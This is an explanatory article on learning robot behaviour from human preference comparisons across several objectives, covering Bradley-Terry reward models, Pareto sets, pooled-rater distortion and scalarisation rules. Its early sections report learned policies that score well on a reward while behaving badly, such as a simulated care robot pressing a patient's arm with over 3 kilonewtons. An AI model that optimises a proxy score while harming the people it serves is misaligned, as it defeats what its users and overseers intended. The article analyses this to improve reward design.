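# Learning robot behaviour from human preferences over several objectives: Pareto-set methods and single rewards compared

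## What does it mean to learn a robot's trade-offs from human preferences?

Learning trade-offs from human preferences is a branch of robot learning in which people compare examples of a robot's behaviour, and a computer works out from their answers what makes the behaviour good. It combines two older fields. Preference-based reinforcement learning replaces a hand-written score with human comparisons. Multi-objective reinforcement learning handles tasks with several objectives, where no single way of acting is best for all of them. For example, a robot arm that moves faster is often less gentle. The aim is to learn a set of good compromises from people's judgements, so that a user can pick one.

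### A robot arm closing a drawer

One of the 50 tasks in Meta-World, a widely used test suite for robotic manipulation, is to push a drawer shut with a simulated arm. As *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes, the program controlling the arm receives 39 numbers at every time step: the position of the gripper, how far open it is, the position and orientation of up to two objects, all of these quantities one step earlier, and the position of the goal. It outputs four numbers, three for how far the gripper should move in each direction and one for the position of its fingers.

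The *policy* is the rule that turns the 39 state numbers into the four action numbers. It is usually a neural network, and strictly it gives a probability for each possible action, so that the arm can try variations. The record of states and actions from one full run is a *trajectory*, and a short piece of it is a *segment*.

After each action the program also receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when things are going well, for instance when the drawer is nearly shut. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

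return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. *Reinforcement learning* methods adjust a policy by trial and error to increase its expected return. The arm acts, the algorithm makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely, and the cycle repeats, often for millions of steps.

### Why the reward is hard to write

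The algorithm optimises whatever the reward measures, so it is important to get the reward right. This proved difficult in Meta-World. Its designers first wrote a reward for picking up an object and carrying it over a wall, then cut that reward down to fit the other tasks. McLean and colleagues report that, on some tasks, optimising the resulting reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. The designers then rewrote the rewards as 50 mostly separate functions. They wanted these to be easy to learn from, to avoid forcing movements that the task did not need, and to stay on a similar scale, but found it hard to achieve all of this at once. With the new rewards, a standard algorithm succeeds about 90% of the time on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

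Trial and error of this kind is common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications on self-driving in which the researchers explained how they chose their rewards. All eight teams wrote a weighted sum of features and adjusted it by hand until the car drove acceptably.

More recent methods use a language model to write reward code and revise it based on how the resulting policies perform. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods, which still rely on trial and error. In one round on a button-pressing task, the language model wrote eight candidate rewards. The best produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

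Policies with high scores also sometimes behaved badly. A simulated care robot that was meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. On two tasks in which a humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 learned policies passed 75% of the reference score, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors, so their ratings are weak evidence. The simulator measured the force on the arm, so that result does not depend on the raters.

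A task description usually states what to achieve but leaves out most of how to do it. "Close the drawer" doesn't specify the speed, the force or how close the elbow may come to a person's face. With a hand-written reward, the engineer decides these details. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that the engineer is the wrong person to make this decision. The engineer has to guess both what the users want and how the reward values will change the behaviour, and the second guess is hard even when the first is right. For example, doubling the reward for a power plant's output may not double the output.

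### Comparisons in place of a written reward

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a method on this, and most later work in the field descends from it. The method runs in a loop:

1. The current policy acts, and the computer stores the trajectories.
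2. The computer picks two segments and shows them to a person as video clips, one to two seconds long. The person chooses the better one, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. The computer records the choice and fits a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts a reward for each step, so that the predictions explain the choices collected so far.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on the predicted rewards. The improved policy supplies new clips.

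Step 3 needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards summed over clip 1 and clip 2. The probability that the person prefers clip 1 is then

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Suppose the reward model gives a smooth closing of the drawer a total of 3 and a jerky one a total of 2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the person will choose the smooth clip with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The prediction depends only on this difference, so adding the same constant to the reward of every step doesn't change it if the clips are equally long. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise predicts who will win, and a rating means little on its own.

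Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*

loss = −Σ [μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)],

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0; for a tie both are one half. In the drawer example the loss is 0.31 if the person picks the smooth clip and 1.31 if they pick the jerky one, so a surprising answer pulls harder on the network. A tie pulls the two totals together. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for slips, by assuming that one answer in ten is random. That lowers the 0.73 to 0.71, and it stops the model from ever being certain of an answer.

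The method needed little human time. With 700 comparisons, it came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although it never saw the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers were anywhere from half as efficient to just as efficient as answers from a program that knew the true reward. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward existed, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in less than an hour. The comparisons had to continue throughout training. When the team collected them all at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, one player trained this way avoided losing points but did not try to score, so its rallies went on without end.

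The standard versions of the robotics tasks in this work penalise large motor torques, but the team removed the penalty because a viewer cannot see torque in a video. A robot can learn from clips only the objectives that a viewer can judge in them, which excludes some important ones for a robot arm. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, raters' judgements of task success correlated strongly with the benchmark on Meta-World (0.78) but only weakly on the care tasks (0.36), where success depends on things like contact force.

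When the person declined to compare a pair of clips, the computer left that pair out of the data. This is sensible if the person was confused or a clip was unclear. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that declining can also be rational, as when one clip is faster, the other is safer, and neither is better outright.

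### Several numbers instead of one

The same difficulty arises with real robot arms. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that sets a table. It should put the cutlery in the right places, take care with fragile plates, avoid pointing a knife at anyone and finish in a reasonable time. To say which of two runs is better overall, a person must decide how much each of these goals matters. Two people may decide differently, as may one person on two different days, and the single label they give doesn't show why they chose one run over the other.

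A *vector reward* gives a separate number at each step for each *objective*, meaning each respect in which behaviour can be better or worse. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts Meta-World's drawer task to use a vector reward with two entries. The first measures the robot arm's progress towards closing the drawer, and the second is minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action, which penalises effort. Summing each entry separately over a run gives a vector return.

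Separate numbers for each objective also make a robot's behaviour easier to question. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. With a single reward, the explanation might be that swerving would have lowered the expected return by 3.451, which wouldn't help the owner. With separate objectives, the owner could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute the estimate, or accept it and disagree with the trade-off.

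The price is that vectors have no natural order from worst to best. Take four policies for the same arm, with scores for speed and safety on which higher is better:

| Policy | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 10 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. B dominates D because it is both faster and safer, so nobody who cares only about speed and safety has a reason to choose D. In every other pair in the table, one policy is faster and the other is safer. A is faster than B but less safe, C is safer than B but slower, and even D is safer than A and faster than C.

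A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available policy dominates it. Here A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, so they form the *Pareto set*. Their scores, (10, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 10), form the *Pareto front*, although Hayes and colleagues instead use "Pareto front" for the policies themselves. A real arm has far more than four possible policies, and its front may contain infinitely many points, so algorithms search for a manageable sample. Researchers often judge a sample by its hypervolume, the size of the region of scores it dominates.

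Dominance requires no exchange rate between speed and safety. It is unaffected by a change of units, or by any other rescaling that keeps the order of the scores on each objective. But without an exchange rate, it cannot choose among A, B and C. Choosing requires a *scalarisation*, a rule that turns the vector into one number. The most common is a weighted sum, which is simple but can miss some Pareto-optimal policies, including B, whatever the weights.

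The weights in such a sum are non-negative and add up to one. Much of the multi-objective literature calls these weights "preferences"; Adikari and colleagues, for example, call a pair such as (0.6, 0.4) a "preference profile". In the tradition of Christiano's method, a preference is instead a person's judgement that one behaviour is better than another. This second sense is the useful one for learning from people, because someone can say at once which of two clips they prefer without knowing whether safety counts for 0.4 or 0.6 of their opinion.

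### One person with several aims, or several people

A robot may face trade-offs for two reasons. One person may care about several things, like a host who wants the table set quickly and without broken plates, or several people may want different things from the same robot. The mathematics looks similar in both cases, but the practical problems differ.

When the preferences come from one person, the difficulty is interpreting their answers. Someone who chooses the faster clip may care most about speed, or the difference in safety may have been too small to notice. Torne and colleagues address this by asking the person to name each aspect in ordinary words and judge it separately.

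Different people may give clear answers that contradict one another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, describe the dilemma this creates for a company that sells robots to the public. A single policy for everybody tends to neglect minority preferences, but a separate policy for each user has to be trained on the few, error-prone labels that user supplies. Separate policies also multiply the work of checking. The United States, for example, requires software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation for medical powered leg exoskeletons. Kim, Lee and colleagues propose sorting users into a small number of groups with similar tastes and training one policy per group, though they have tested this only on simulated walking robots.

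People may also differ in what they can judge. Adikari and colleagues point out that a layperson can tell whether a robot has placed an object correctly, but assessing the stability of the grasp or the long-term wear on the machine takes an expert. Combining both kinds of answer in one reward weakens the influence of the expert's answers.

An "objective" can mean either an entry in the environment's reward or a *teacher*, the field's word for whoever answers the comparisons. The distinction matters because the numbers of entries and teachers can differ. The drawer experiment has two reward entries, progress and low effort, and two teachers. Both teachers are *scripted*, meaning that a program answers from a hidden reward. One weights the entries (0.6, 0.4) and the other (0.4, 0.6), and the system learns one reward per teacher. A hopping robot experiment in the same work has three entries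 and two teachers.

Using the scores in the table, a person who puts a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety values policy A at 6.4 and policy B at 4. A person with the opposite weights values A at 4.6 and B at 4. Both prefer A, so B is Pareto-optimal when the objectives are speed and safety, but not when the objectives are these two people's satisfaction. If either person values balance for its own sake, a weighted sum misdescribes that person's preferences, and B may belong in the Pareto set.

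### What a system may have to learn

To offer users a choice of trade-offs, a robot needs information about what the objectives are, which compromises between them are possible, and which compromise a given user wants. Any of the three may be unknown at the start, and methods differ mainly in which ones they assume are known.

Learning the objectives means finding out what people care about, in this case speed and safety, and how to score a piece of behaviour on each. Most multi-objective reinforcement learning skips this step because a programmer has already written a reward for every objective. But rewards are hard to write, and this approach needs one per objective. The rewards can instead be learned from people's comparisons of behaviour. This is easiest when people state which aspect they are judging, and much harder when they give only an overall verdict.

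Learning the set of compromises means finding A, B and C and discarding D. This is mostly a computational problem. The algorithm has to train many policies, or one adjustable policy, to cover the front. Adikari and colleagues, for instance, train six policies side by side on the rewards learned from their teachers.

Learning what a given user wants comes last and can be the easiest part. If the set of behaviours is small, the user can look at the scores and choose one. If it is large, the system can again use comparisons, this time to find which existing behaviour the user prefers. Christiano's original method does not separate these steps. It learns one reward and trains one policy, so the people who answer the comparison questions determine the trade-off through the reward model. If the owner later decides that a child in the house makes safety more important, that robot needs new comparisons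 and new training, whereas a robot that already has A, B and C can switch from A to C at once.

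## When is a single reward enough, and what does it lose?

One reward number per step is enough when the robot has a single user who can consistently rank any two behaviours and whose trade-off between speed and safety stays fixed. A classic theorem of decision theory shows why. Real users and groups of raters often don't meet these conditions, and a single reward then leaves out information the robot needs.

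### The case for one number

The general claim is called the *reward hypothesis*. In the version by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The hypothesis is compatible with people having several aims. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If its owner has a settled view of how much each is worth, one number can express all three. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes the same point about animals. Having many drives does not refute the hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine hunger, thirst and the rest into a single quantity.

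The theorem behind this comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences over gambles. A robot's policy is a gamble in this sense, because its runs can turn out differently. The theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the person prefers.
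- *Continuity*: if the person ranks A over B over C, some chance of A, with C otherwise, is exactly as good as B for certain.

A person whose preferences satisfy all four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of one number, the *utility*. Only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, so we can give C a utility of 0 and A a utility of 1. The continuity axiom then lets us measure the utility of B by asking the person what chance of A would make the gamble as good as B. If they say 70%, the utility of B is 0.7. Their answer reflects how they weigh speed against safety, so they don't have to state a weight.

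This utility is defined for a whole run, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward depending only on the current step exists exactly when a fifth axiom also holds. In effect, the utility of a run must equal the reward of its first step plus a discount factor times the utility of the rest. A preference for predictable results can violate this axiom. Suppose the robot first receives 0 or 1 point at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. To finish with the same total every time, it must remember how many points it first received. The usual fix is to include that number in the state.

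People who will not rank speed against safety violate the completeness axiom. Declining to rank two runs is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between a fast, risky run and a slow, safe one should prefer the fast run if it becomes slightly faster, while someone who cannot rank the two may still decline to choose. Drago and colleagues recount that von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness, and that Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that forcing a choice on such a person violates their rationality. Without this axiom, the person's ranking has gaps, but several utilities together can represent it. The person then clearly prefers one option only when it is better on all of them, which is Pareto dominance. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals with incomparable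 options.

Refusing to give up any safety for any gain in speed violates the continuity axiom, and a hard limit on average risk can violate the independence axiom. But many users do have a rough exchange rate between safety and speed, and for a single user like this, the theorem is a good argument for a single reward.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Now suppose that each rater is consistent but the raters differ. Take policies A, B and C from the earlier table, with speed and safety scores of (10, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 10). Let 60% of the raters judge only by speed and 40% only by safety. The speed raters rank A over B over C, and the safety raters rank them in reverse. So A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60% of comparisons.

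Christiano's method pools these answers and fits one reward. At the best Bradley-Terry fit, the win rates that the model predicts for each policy add up to the same total as its observed win rates. By symmetry, the reward gap g between A and B equals the gap between B and C. For policy A this gives

σ(g) + σ(2g) = 0.6 + 0.6,

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward gap of x. The solution is g ≈ 0.27. The fitted model predicts that A beats B 57% of the time and C 63% of the time. These are close to the observed 60%, so the fit looks reasonable.

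The gaps are small because the raters disagree. But an algorithm that maximises reward picks the highest value, however small the gap, so it trains the robot to act like A for everyone. The 40% who care about safety get the least safe policy of the three. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) say in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that such a fit describes a "mythical user". Here, this user slightly prefers speed and makes many mistakes, unlike any actual rater.

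Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of the problem using the term *hidden context*, which means anything that affects a person's answer but is missing from the reward model's input. In this example, the hidden context is whether the rater cares about speed or safety, but it could also be the day of the week or the instructions the rater received. They prove that Bradley-Terry learning ranks the options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option wins against the others. The counts in this example are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C.

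The proof is based on the equation above, which shows that the fit matches each option's predicted wins to its observed wins. An option's predicted wins rise with its reward, so the option that wins more gets the higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any option any reward. A neural network trained on a few hundred clips satisfies these assumptions only roughly.

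The Borda count is an old voting rule with well-known oddities. One is that the winner can depend on options that nobody would choose. Add policy D, with scores of (3, 3), to the comparisons:

| Share of comparisons won | against A | against B | against C | against D | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0.40 |
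| D | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | – | 0.33 |

B's unanimous wins over D now put it first, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a similar example, in which three of five people like blue best but red wins the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) links this tendency to language models whose answers feel like a "safe average". In robot learning, the clips come from what the policy has tried so far, so the winner may depend on how training has gone.

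Raters can also gain by lying. If the safety raters in the three-policy example claim to prefer B to C, B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for a count of 0.7 against A's 0.6. The safety raters then get B, which they prefer to A.

A deeper problem is that comparisons give little information about how much people care. If the scores are utilities on a common scale, the average utility over all raters is 6.4 for A, 4.6 for C and 4 for B. The Borda count puts B above C, so it already gets the order wrong. If safety matters twice as much to the safety raters as these scores suggest, C has the highest average, 8.6 against 6.8 for A, but every rater still gives the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. They also identify a case where the learned ranking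 agrees with average utility, which is when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every option in the same way. An example is when raters have the same preferences but sometimes make mistakes.

Random mistakes in people's answers can even help, because people make fewer of them when the difference matters more to them. Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility is still lost with such answers using *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. Distortion depends on β, which measures how strongly a difference in utility affects a person's answer. When β is large, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 if each user gives only one comparison. The pooled Bradley-Terry fit has a distortion of at least about β. So some of the loss comes from relying on comparisons, and some from how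 the standard method combines them.

In the first example, the safety raters (40%) lose out because everyone has to get the same behaviour. A better voting rule would not help them, because A beats both B and C by a majority and also has the highest average score if the scores are taken at face value.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* as a partial remedy. Instead of one value per option, the model predicts a range of values, for example a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that option a beats option b becomes

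P(a ≻ b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training again makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. A large σ marks an option whose value depends on something the model cannot observe. It does not measure a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as more comparisons arrive.

The first test used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number. Each option from 0.8 upwards was worth either double its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip, so every option's average worth was still its number. Ordinary preference learning instead followed the Borda count, which ranks an option at 0.9 level with one at 0.4. The distributional model correctly gave the options above 0.8 a large spread of values.

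The second test used comparisons of chatbot answers, because half of that dataset came from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging harmlessness. The visible text explained 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when the team mixed the two without labels. A low value can therefore reveal hidden disagreement. The distributional models also allow a cautious rule that scores each answer by the low end of its range. A standard model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. With the cautious rule, one distributional model preferred it for 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. Without the rule, the distributional models did worse than the standard one, at 30% and 32%.

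For a robot with several kinds of user, this is a warning signal and a way to avoid controversial behaviour, but it doesn't recover the objectives. The formula treats the values of two options as independent, so it doesn't capture that the raters who like A dislike C. A cautious rule also still gives everyone the same behaviour.

### Why no weighted sum selects the balanced policy

A different difficulty remains even if a programmer has already written correct rewards for speed and safety, and a single user states the weights. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the policies score

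A: 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w
B: 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4
C: w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w.

When w is 0.5, A and C both score 5.5. For any other w, one of them scores higher than 5.5. B always scores 4, so it is never the top policy. A user who wants moderate speed and moderate safety will get either the fast, risky policy or the slow, safe one, whatever weight they try.

On a graph of speed against safety, B lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (5.5, 5.5). A front that bends inwards like this is *non-convex*. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, use such fronts to argue against the view that one reward suffices for all of intelligence. Defenders of that view point out that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that no linear weighting favours the solutions in the inward part of the front.

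The argument applies to rewards built as weighted sums of fixed objectives. A reward learned from scratch is more flexible, because it can be highest at moderate speed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some single reward. One user who consistently chose B's clips could therefore teach a robot to act like B.

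Skalse and Abate consider this test too easy, because learning algorithms in robotics rarely find the best policy. They also require the reward to rank all the imperfect policies correctly. Under this stricter test, a single per-step reward can reproduce a rule for combining objectives only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Ranking policies by their score on their worst objective fails except in degenerate cases, as does maximising speed once safety has reached a threshold.

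### Tossing a coin between the extremes

Weighted sums have a good defence. Suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each run and follows A on heads and C on tails. Its average scores are

½ × (10, 1) + ½ × (1, 10) = (5.5, 5.5),

which is better than B on both objectives. B was Pareto-optimal only because the robot had to choose one of the four policies in the table. If it may also toss coins, and only averages matter, nobody has a reason to want B.

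*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for any two policies, following one with probability λ and the other otherwise gives the corresponding weighted average of their returns. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that the robot doesn't need to choose between the policies in advance. A policy that depends only on the current state, and chooses randomly among actions at each step, can reach every point on the line between two achievable average returns. The set of achievable average returns is therefore convex, though researchers had assumed the opposite for more than a decade. It follows that every Pareto-optimal policy of this kind maximises some weighted sum of the objectives.

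In practice this result is hard to use. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the set of achievable averages has flat faces and sharp corners when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Deterministic policies sit at the corners, and mixtures lie on the faces between them. With w at exactly 0.5, A, C and every mixture of them score 5.5, so the algorithm may return any of them, not necessarily the even mixture. With w at 0.51, A scores 5.59 and C scores 5.41, so the algorithm chooses A alone. A user who gradually shifts weight from safety to speed therefore sees no change until the robot suddenly switches from C to A.

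Lu and colleagues address this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. The bonus rounds off the flat faces, so nearby weights lead to slightly different mixtures. Their algorithm, CAPQL, achieved the best results at the time on several simulated robotics tasks.

The defence fails if the robot must be deterministic, a requirement that makes its behaviour easier to predict and test. Lu and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies anyway. Without mixtures, only the corner points and isolated policies such as B remain, and Qiu and colleagues confirm that weighted sums can then miss Pareto-optimal policies.

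### Averages and single runs

The coin toss also fails users who care about each run, such as someone the robot feeds or dresses. Its scores average (5.5, 5.5), but every run is either fast and risky or slow and safe.

To see the difference in numbers, suppose the user judges behaviour by whichever of the two scores is worse. A designer can apply this rule to the average scores, or apply it to each run and then take the average:

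| Policy | Average scores | Rule applied to the averages | Rule applied to each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| C | (1, 10) | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss | (5.5, 5.5) | 5.5 | 1 |

The coin toss is the best option in one column and ties for last in the other. Researchers call the first quantity *scalarised expected return* and the second *expected scalarised return*. The two are always equal for a weighted sum, so the distinction matters only for other rules. It also arises with a single objective. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble averages 5.5.

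Which quantity is right depends on the use. A warehouse owner who cares about monthly output and breakages can reasonably use averages over thousands of runs, but a patient who receives one treatment cannot. An arm that can switch between fast and careful movement many times within one run is an in-between case, because random choices at each step may bring every run close to the average. The fast moments are still risky, so this helps only if risk adds up over time and no single moment determines the outcome.

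### Scoring rules that can select the balanced policy

The usual alternative to a weighted sum is *Chebyshev scalarisation*, also spelled Tchebycheff. It starts from the best score that any policy achieves on each objective, here 10 for speed and 10 for safety. It then measures how far a policy falls short on each, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest:

cost = max over objectives i of wᵢ × (best scoreᵢ − scoreᵢ).

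The rule selects the policy whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. A falls short by 0 on speed and 9 on safety, so with equal weights of 0.5 its larger weighted shortfall is 4.5. The figure for C is also 4.5. B has the smallest, at 3, because it falls short by 6 on both. The rule selects B for any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6, A above 0.6, and C below 0.4, so a user can reach all three policies by changing the weights.

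Qiu and colleagues prove in general that every Pareto-optimal policy has the lowest cost for some weights, whether or not policies may be random. The weighted Chebyshev rule considers only the largest shortfall, so when two policies tie on that, the algorithm may return one that is worse on another objective. A smoothed version of the formula reduces this problem. Qiu and colleagues' learning algorithms work only for random policies, and they leave the deterministic case open. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule in an actor-critic method, which trains a policy network together with a second network that predicts returns.

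Another family of rules lets the designer choose how much balance matters. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, study it for language models. It combines rewards r₁, r₂ and so on as

(w₁r₁ᵖ + w₂r₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p at most 1.

When p is 1, this is the weighted sum. With equal weights, A scores 5.5 and B scores 4. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, so A scores about 3.2 and B still scores 4. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worse score counts, so A scores 1 and B scores 4. Lowering p therefore moves the choice from the extremes to the balanced policy.

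None of these rules settles whether to allow coin tosses. Under the Chebyshev rule with equal weights, where lower is better, the coin toss's average scores give a value of 2.25, compared with 3 for B. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a more general result. If a rule's value always improves when one objective improves, and the designer applies the rule to averages, then some mixture of deterministic Pareto-optimal policies is optimal, and it needs no more policies than there are objectives. A designer who wants B has to forbid mixtures or apply the rule to each run.

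*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result. It proves that the highest achievable worst average return equals the highest value of a weighted sum, for one particular choice of weights. In the example, those weights are one half each, and both values are 5.5. But A alone also reaches 5.5 under that weighted sum, while its worst score is 1. The weighted sum therefore gives the correct optimal value but not the correct ranking of policies, which Skalse and Abate require.

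Non-linear rules are also harder to optimise. For example, a rule might score a run by the lower of its totals on two objectives. If the run has two steps, with scores of (10, 1) and then (1, 10), the totals are (11, 11) and the rule gives 11. Applying the rule at each step and adding the results gives only 2. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) therefore warn, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, that such a rule has to be applied to the accumulated return, not to each step's reward.

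Non-linear rules are difficult for standard algorithms, which rely on the value of a run being a sum of per-step rewards. Under a non-linear rule, the best next action may depend on earlier steps. For example, a robot arm that has already been fast enough should now be careful. Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences*, handle this by letting the policy depend on the time and the rewards accumulated so far. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, caution that adding such memory can increase the number of states so much that the problem becomes intractable.

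### Changing the trade-off later

A reward that suits its user today may not suit them later, because it fixes one trade-off. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that aims to reduce both travel times and pollution. Both can be priced in money, so a weighted sum is appropriate. But the price of pollution credits changes daily, and computing a new plan every day may be infeasible. It can be better to compute a set of plans once, with an optimal plan for every possible price, and choose from it each day.

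In other cases nobody can state the weights. Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among real alternatives. If a method needs the weights before training, people have to set them before they have any real alternatives to compare.

When priorities among the objectives change, a designer with a separate reward for each objective can adjust the weights and retrain the policy without asking people for more judgements, whereas a designer with one reward learned from overall verdicts, as in Christiano's method, also needs new comparisons. Combining the objectives with a non-linear rule doesn't remove the need for a new policy. Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a single policy trained to be fair under one user's preferences doesn't carry over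 to users with different preferences.

Retraining isn't always necessary. Xiong and Singh break a non-linear problem into a series of weighted-sum problems. For language models, they can solve each of these by combining policies already trained for the individual objectives, so changing the trade-off requires almost no further training. This shortcut relies on a formula for language models that keeps the new model close to an original one, so it doesn't transfer directly to a robot arm trained from scratch.

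Training a set of policies takes more computation than training one. The extra computation is worthwhile if the trade-off is likely to change, if users differ, or if nobody can state the weights in advance. If a factory can put a price on every second of delay and every broken part, and only the yearly total matters, it can add up the costs and train a single policy.

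## How is a set of behaviours scored, and on which tests?

Whether a set of policies justifies its extra computation depends partly on how researchers score it. Each policy has an average return for each objective, so comparing two sets means reducing a table of returns to one or two numbers. Researchers use four main measures, and which set scores better sometimes depends on the measure.

### Hypervolume

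The most common measure is the *hypervolume*, the size of the region of scores that the set dominates, measured from a corner called the *reference point*. For example, a plot could have speed on the horizontal axis, safety on the vertical axis and the reference point at (0, 0). Policy A, at (10, 1), dominates a rectangle with an area of 10, and so does policy C, at (1, 10). The rectangles overlap in a square with an area of 1, so A and C together have a hypervolume of 19. Policy B, at (4, 4), dominates a square with an area of 16, of which 7 already lies inside the two rectangles. Adding B therefore raises the hypervolume by 9, to 28. Policy D, at (3, 3), adds nothing because it lies inside B's square.

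A set that dominates another always has the larger hypervolume. Adikari and colleagues say the measure is popular because of this guarantee, which no other common measure offers.

However, the researcher has to choose the reference point, and that choice can change which behaviour scores higher. From (0, 0), B alone scores 16 and A alone scores 10. From (−10, −10), A alone scores 20 × 11 = 220 and B alone scores 14 × 14 = 196. With a distant reference point, leaving out a compromise such as B also lowers the set's score by a smaller share. B adds 9 to the score in both cases, which is 32% of the total from (0, 0) but 3% from (−10, −10).

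The score also depends on the units. With the reference point at (−10, −10), A and C both score 220. If an engineer records speed in units ten times smaller and keeps the same reference point, A's score rises to 1,210 but C's only to 400. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that hypervolume favours objectives with larger numbers. To correct this, they rescale each objective so that the best front runs from 0 to 1, and measure from the lowest corner.

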